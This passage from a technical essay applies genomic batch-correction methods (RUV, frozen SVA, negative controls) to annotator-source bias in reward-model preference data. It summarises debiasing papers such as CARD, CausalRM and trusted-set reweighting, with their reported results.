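| RUV-2, true controls | 0.17 | 0.67 |
| RUV-2, poor controls | 0.74 | 0.67 |
| RUV-2 with shrinkage, true controls | 0.23 | 0.34 |
| Replicates | 0.32 | 0.30 |

The poor controls were genes that the condition did affect, and using them was worse than making no correction. Under full confounding, RUV-2 has the same error as no correction, because uncorrected data keep all of the unwanted variation, while RUV-2 removes all of the wanted variation along with it. Shrinkage halves the error by removing half of the sum of the wanted and unwanted effects. This is the best guess without knowing how much of the sum is unwanted, because the simulation gave both effects the same typical size. Jacob and colleagues also gave the method the true ratio of the noise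 to the unwanted effects, which an analyst would have to guess with real data.

Correction with replicates works about as well with confounding as without it. Each replicate is a second measurement of the same sample under different technical conditions, so the difference between the two contains only unwanted variation and noise. *A new normalization for Nanostring nCounter gene expression data* describes a version, RUV-III, that combines replicates with negative controls. The replicates have to span batches. *How data analysis affects power, reproducibility and biological insight of RNA-seq studies* notes that replicates don't help under perfect confounding, when each set of replicates comes from a single batch. Bridge items are the equivalent of replicates in preference data.

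Laboratories also disagree about what makes a good control. One option is a spike-in, foreign material that the laboratory adds to every sample in a known amount. In *Assessing and removing the effect of unwanted technical variations in microbiome data*, spike-ins alone were the worst set of controls, and adding naturally occurring microbes that seemed unaffected by the biology gave the best results. *Removing unwanted variation from large-scale RNA sequencing data with PRPS* accepts any set of genes as controls if using it improves the corrected data on various measures. That works when biologists already know some of the right answers, so a team with preference data would need some known preferences to check against.

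### Correcting one new sample at a time

A medical test has to classify patients who arrive one by one, when neither their diagnosis nor their batch is known. *Removing batch effects for prediction problems with frozen surrogate variable analysis* (Parker, Corrada Bravo and Leek, 2018) adapts SVA to this case. The method cleans the training data with ordinary SVA, trains a classifier on the result, and keeps the gene weights and sensitivities fixed. When a new sample arrives, the method adds it to the training data, uses the fixed weights to estimate the hidden factor's value for that sample, and subtracts the factor's effect using the fixed sensitivities. The classifier then classifies the cleaned sample.

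In simulations, the method improved predictions on new samples when batch and outcome were moderately correlated in the training data. The benefit fell away once the correlation exceeded 0.85, because SVA could no longer separate the two. In nine real studies, accuracy rose significantly in five, from 61% to 69% in one and by one to three points in the other four. Parker and colleagues split each study at random, so the new samples came from the same study as the training data. They say the method depends on the hidden factor affecting the same genes to a similar degree in the training data and the new samples.

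Reward models need this kind of correction less than genomic classifiers do. In genomics, the batch distorts the measurements that a classifier receives, whereas an annotator distorts only the label, and a new response that the reward model scores has no label. The frozen method would still apply to traces of the source in the text, such as a generator's style. A team could estimate the style from the response's embedding and subtract it, but if that generator also writes more accurate answers, the subtraction would remove some of the information about accuracy.

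### Finding a negative control for preferences

For preference data, a control would be a pair for which the wanted preference is known in advance, so any other pattern in the labels must come from the source. Each control proposed below can also pick up something other than the source effect.

**Identical responses.** If both responses are the same text, a preference for one can only come from its position or from careless clicking. Identical pairs would show whether position caused the slight lean towards Response 2 (about 53%) in HelpSteer2-Preference, though detecting a lean that small would take about 1,800 pairs. They cannot measure a preference for detail, because both responses are equally detailed, so the two vendors in the earlier example would look the same. Annotators may also notice the duplicate and treat it as a test. To check for this, a buyer could change a few unimportant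 words in some pairs and see whether the position effect stays the same.

Showing different annotators the same pair of real responses in opposite orders avoids the suspicion. The content contributes equally in both orders, so any difference in their choices can be attributed to position. Suppose people choose answer A 73% of the time when it comes second and 65% when it comes first. The log-odds are 1.0 and 0.6, so the content contributes 0.8 and the position adds or subtracts 0.2. This position estimate too contains no information about taste. But it can also become mixed with taste if tired annotators skim a long second answer. The position effect then depends on length, and subtracting it removes part of their opinion of long answers. Estimating the effect separately for short and long pairs would show whether this is happening.

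**Pairs with a checkable answer** can detect some differences in taste. A buyer could show two solutions to the same arithmetic problem, one of them wrong, and make the wrong one longer in half the pairs and shorter in the rest. If annotators choose the wrong solution 10% of the time when it is shorter and 22% when it is longer, length adds about 0.47 to the log-odds. Carelessness alone would raise both error rates equally. Ignorance could also produce this effect, since people who can't check the sum may fall back on length when they would not do so on a subject they know. Giving some annotators the correct answer beforehand would show how much of the effect disappears. The pairs may also fail as spike-ins did, because a pool's behaviour on arithmetic may not predict much about its behaviour on advice.

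Controls for taste in open-ended answers are harder to find. A pair of answers with the same text, one laid out as a paragraph and the other as a list, would work if layout should not matter, but some people read lists faster and have good reason to prefer them. Whether the pair is a control therefore depends on the target the team has declared, whereas a gene's independence from a disease is a biological fact.

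Unlike a blood sample, which contains its own control genes, a preference label has no built-in control. Every candidate control therefore requires a dataset that links the control answers to the ordinary labels from the same annotator or working session. A random session number is enough, and a vendor could supply one without revealing who did the work. Controls can't correct an old dataset that has no such link.

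### Separating relevant from spurious factors

Without that link, a team still has the text of each pair, and researchers have tried to remove unwanted influences from the reward model's internal representation of that text. In *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees*, Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues (2025) assume that a text arises from latent factors, some relevant to people's real preferences and some spurious. They prove that a model can recover the relevant factors, as a group, in two situations.

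In the first, the data include a surrogate, meaning a variable that stands for the spurious influence, such as response length. The relevant factors are then defined as all those independent of the surrogate. Changing the surrogate must also noticeably shift every spurious factor. Their method, called CARD, trains a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses a text into a short list of numbers and reconstructs the text from them. Its loss is

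loss = reconstruction error + *β* · KL + *λ* · dependence( relevant factors, surrogate )

The KL term keeps the factors close to an assumed distribution, and the last term penalises any remaining link with the surrogate. An ordinary Bradley–Terry reward model then learns only from the relevant factors.

The second situation needs no surrogate, but it needs several labellers and a record of which one made each choice. Every labeller must care about all the relevant factors, and no spurious factor may influence all of them. The factors that influence every labeller are then the relevant ones. These conditions are demanding. If everyone favours long answers, length is wrongly treated as relevant. If only the pharmacists notice a wrong dose, accuracy about doses is excluded. Both results therefore need some record of the hidden context, either a surrogate or the labellers' identities.

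Ng and colleagues tested only the surrogate case on text. In one dataset, they added the phrase "Yes, you are right" so that it usually accompanied the correct answer in training, then weakened that link in testing. In another, built from shoe reviews, positive training reviews mentioned colour and negative ones mentioned size. The table gives each model's lowest accuracy as the link varied.

| Reward model | Planted phrase | Shoe reviews |
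|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 47% | 31% |
| CARD | 63% | 60% |
| Random scores | 49% | 49% |

On the shoe reviews, a reward model trained on all the autoencoder's factors, relevant and spurious together, already reached 55%, so CARD's advantage there does not come mainly from separating them. The separation had a clearer effect on the model's measured reliance on the planted concept, which fell from 0.42 to 0.15.

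Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, need no surrogate. Their model, CausalRM, splits its representation of a response into a "causal" part of 128 numbers and a "non-causal" part of 512, and only the causal part determines the reward. As in Kobalczyk and van der Schaar's adversarial model, training pits the representation against a second network, which here tries to predict the label from the non-causal part:

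loss = *L*(preference) + *λ*₁ · KL(causal) + *λ*₂ · *L*(reconstruction) + *λ*₃ · KL(non-causal) − *λ*₄ · *L*(adversary)

The two KL terms limit how much information each part can hold. Yang and colleagues trained on HH-RLHF, then repeated the experiment after adding "Sure, here is the response:" to 80% of the chosen responses and 20% of the rejected ones. In the altered tests, they added the phrase to 30% of the chosen responses and 30% of the rejected ones.

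| Test pairs | Ordinary reward model | CausalRM |
|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 70.6% | 72.3% |
| Four other datasets | 59.7% | 62.3% |
| HH-RLHF, with planted phrase | 59.2% | 70.6% |
| Four other datasets, with planted phrase | 53.9% | 61.2% |

CausalRM also scored above two existing methods that need to know which bias to remove. The reason it ignored the phrase is less clear. When only one response in a training pair had the phrase, that response was the chosen one about 94% of the time. The loss rewards the causal part for containing anything that predicts the label, and the adversary penalises leaving it in the non-causal part, so in theory the phrase should end up in the causal part. The limits on information probably matter more than the split, since accuracy on the altered HH-RLHF pairs fell to 46.0% without the two KL terms that impose those limits, but only to 67.3% without the adversary.

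Neither paper tested a difference between annotator pools, but the two-vendor example suggests that both methods would get the topic gap wrong under complete confounding. If the vendor is CARD's surrogate, the topic depends on it, so CARD would discard the topic and learn a gap of zero. CausalRM would keep the topic difference because it predicts the labels so well, and would therefore learn the inflated gap of 2.0 instead of the true 0.8.

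### Learning weights from a trusted set

A small set of labels that the team trusts can supply what the text cannot. *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* uses such a set to learn a weight for every training pair:

choose *w* to minimise *L*(trusted set; *θ*(*w*)), where *θ*(*w*) is the model trained on Σ *w*ᵢ · lossᵢ

The algorithm starts with every weight at 1 and trains a small reward model for part of a normal run. It then works backwards through the training steps to calculate how a slight change in each weight would have changed the loss on the trusted set. It lowers the weights of pairs that increased this loss, raises the weights of pairs that reduced it, and continues training. After a complete run, it restarts the model with the new weights. A simpler version computes each weight from the text's embedding, so it can also weight pairs collected later. Weights learned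 with a model of 0.5 billion parameters also improved models of up to 7 billion.

The training data were 155,577 votes from Chatbot Arena. One trusted set contained 6,796 pairs on science, mathematics and coding, and the team tested the models on another 6,796 pairs from the same collections. The weighted model had a test loss of 0.578. The best competing method, which scores each training pair's influence and keeps the top 90%, had a loss of 0.619, and training without weights gave a loss about 15% higher than the weighted model's. A model that gives every pair even odds has a loss of 0.693. The weighted model gave a typical correct choice a probability of about 56%, compared with 54% for the best competing method, so the improvement is modest. The margin was smaller on three other training sets, between 0.025 and 0.033 in loss. The team ran each setting of the competing methods only once.

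All seven authors list an affiliation with Arena, which supplied the votes, or with Hiddenweights, so both organisations have an interest in the result.

The closest test of an unrecorded source used 10,000 votes that Arena had flagged as coming from bots or saboteurs. The team mixed them with human votes without labelling which were which. The algorithm gradually lowered the weights on the flagged votes, and in almost every mixture the model recovered the accuracy it had lost. The trusted set here was 3,000 expert-level votes. In some runs the algorithm overfitted to it, and later adjustments lowered the loss on the trusted votes but raised it on the 547 test votes.

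Learned weights can in principle correct even complete confounding. In the two-vendor example, vendor B's annotators choose the detailed casual answer 35% of the time instead of 50%. If the trusted labels split evenly, giving 1.8 times as much weight to the pairs where the detailed answer won restores the balance, even if nobody knows that vendor B exists. But if the trusted annotators choose the detailed answer 65% of the time, the weight rises to about 3.3 and the reward model learns the trusted annotators' preference for detail instead.

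The trusted set can also introduce source bias. Part of the science and coding set consists of Scale AI's labels from HelpSteer3-Preference, and the rest comes from mathematics problems with verified answers. Since the test pairs came from the same sources, some of the gain may come from learning how Scale AI's annotators judge. The expert-level votes came from Arena, so they cannot correct a bias that all Arena voters share.

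A team that has to buy trusted labels anyway can reduce this problem by drawing the pairs from the old dataset and having two or more recorded sources label them. These pairs also serve as bridge items. The team can compare the new labels with the old ones to see how far the unrecorded source differed from each new source, and compare the new sources with each other to see how much the correction depends on which source it trusts.
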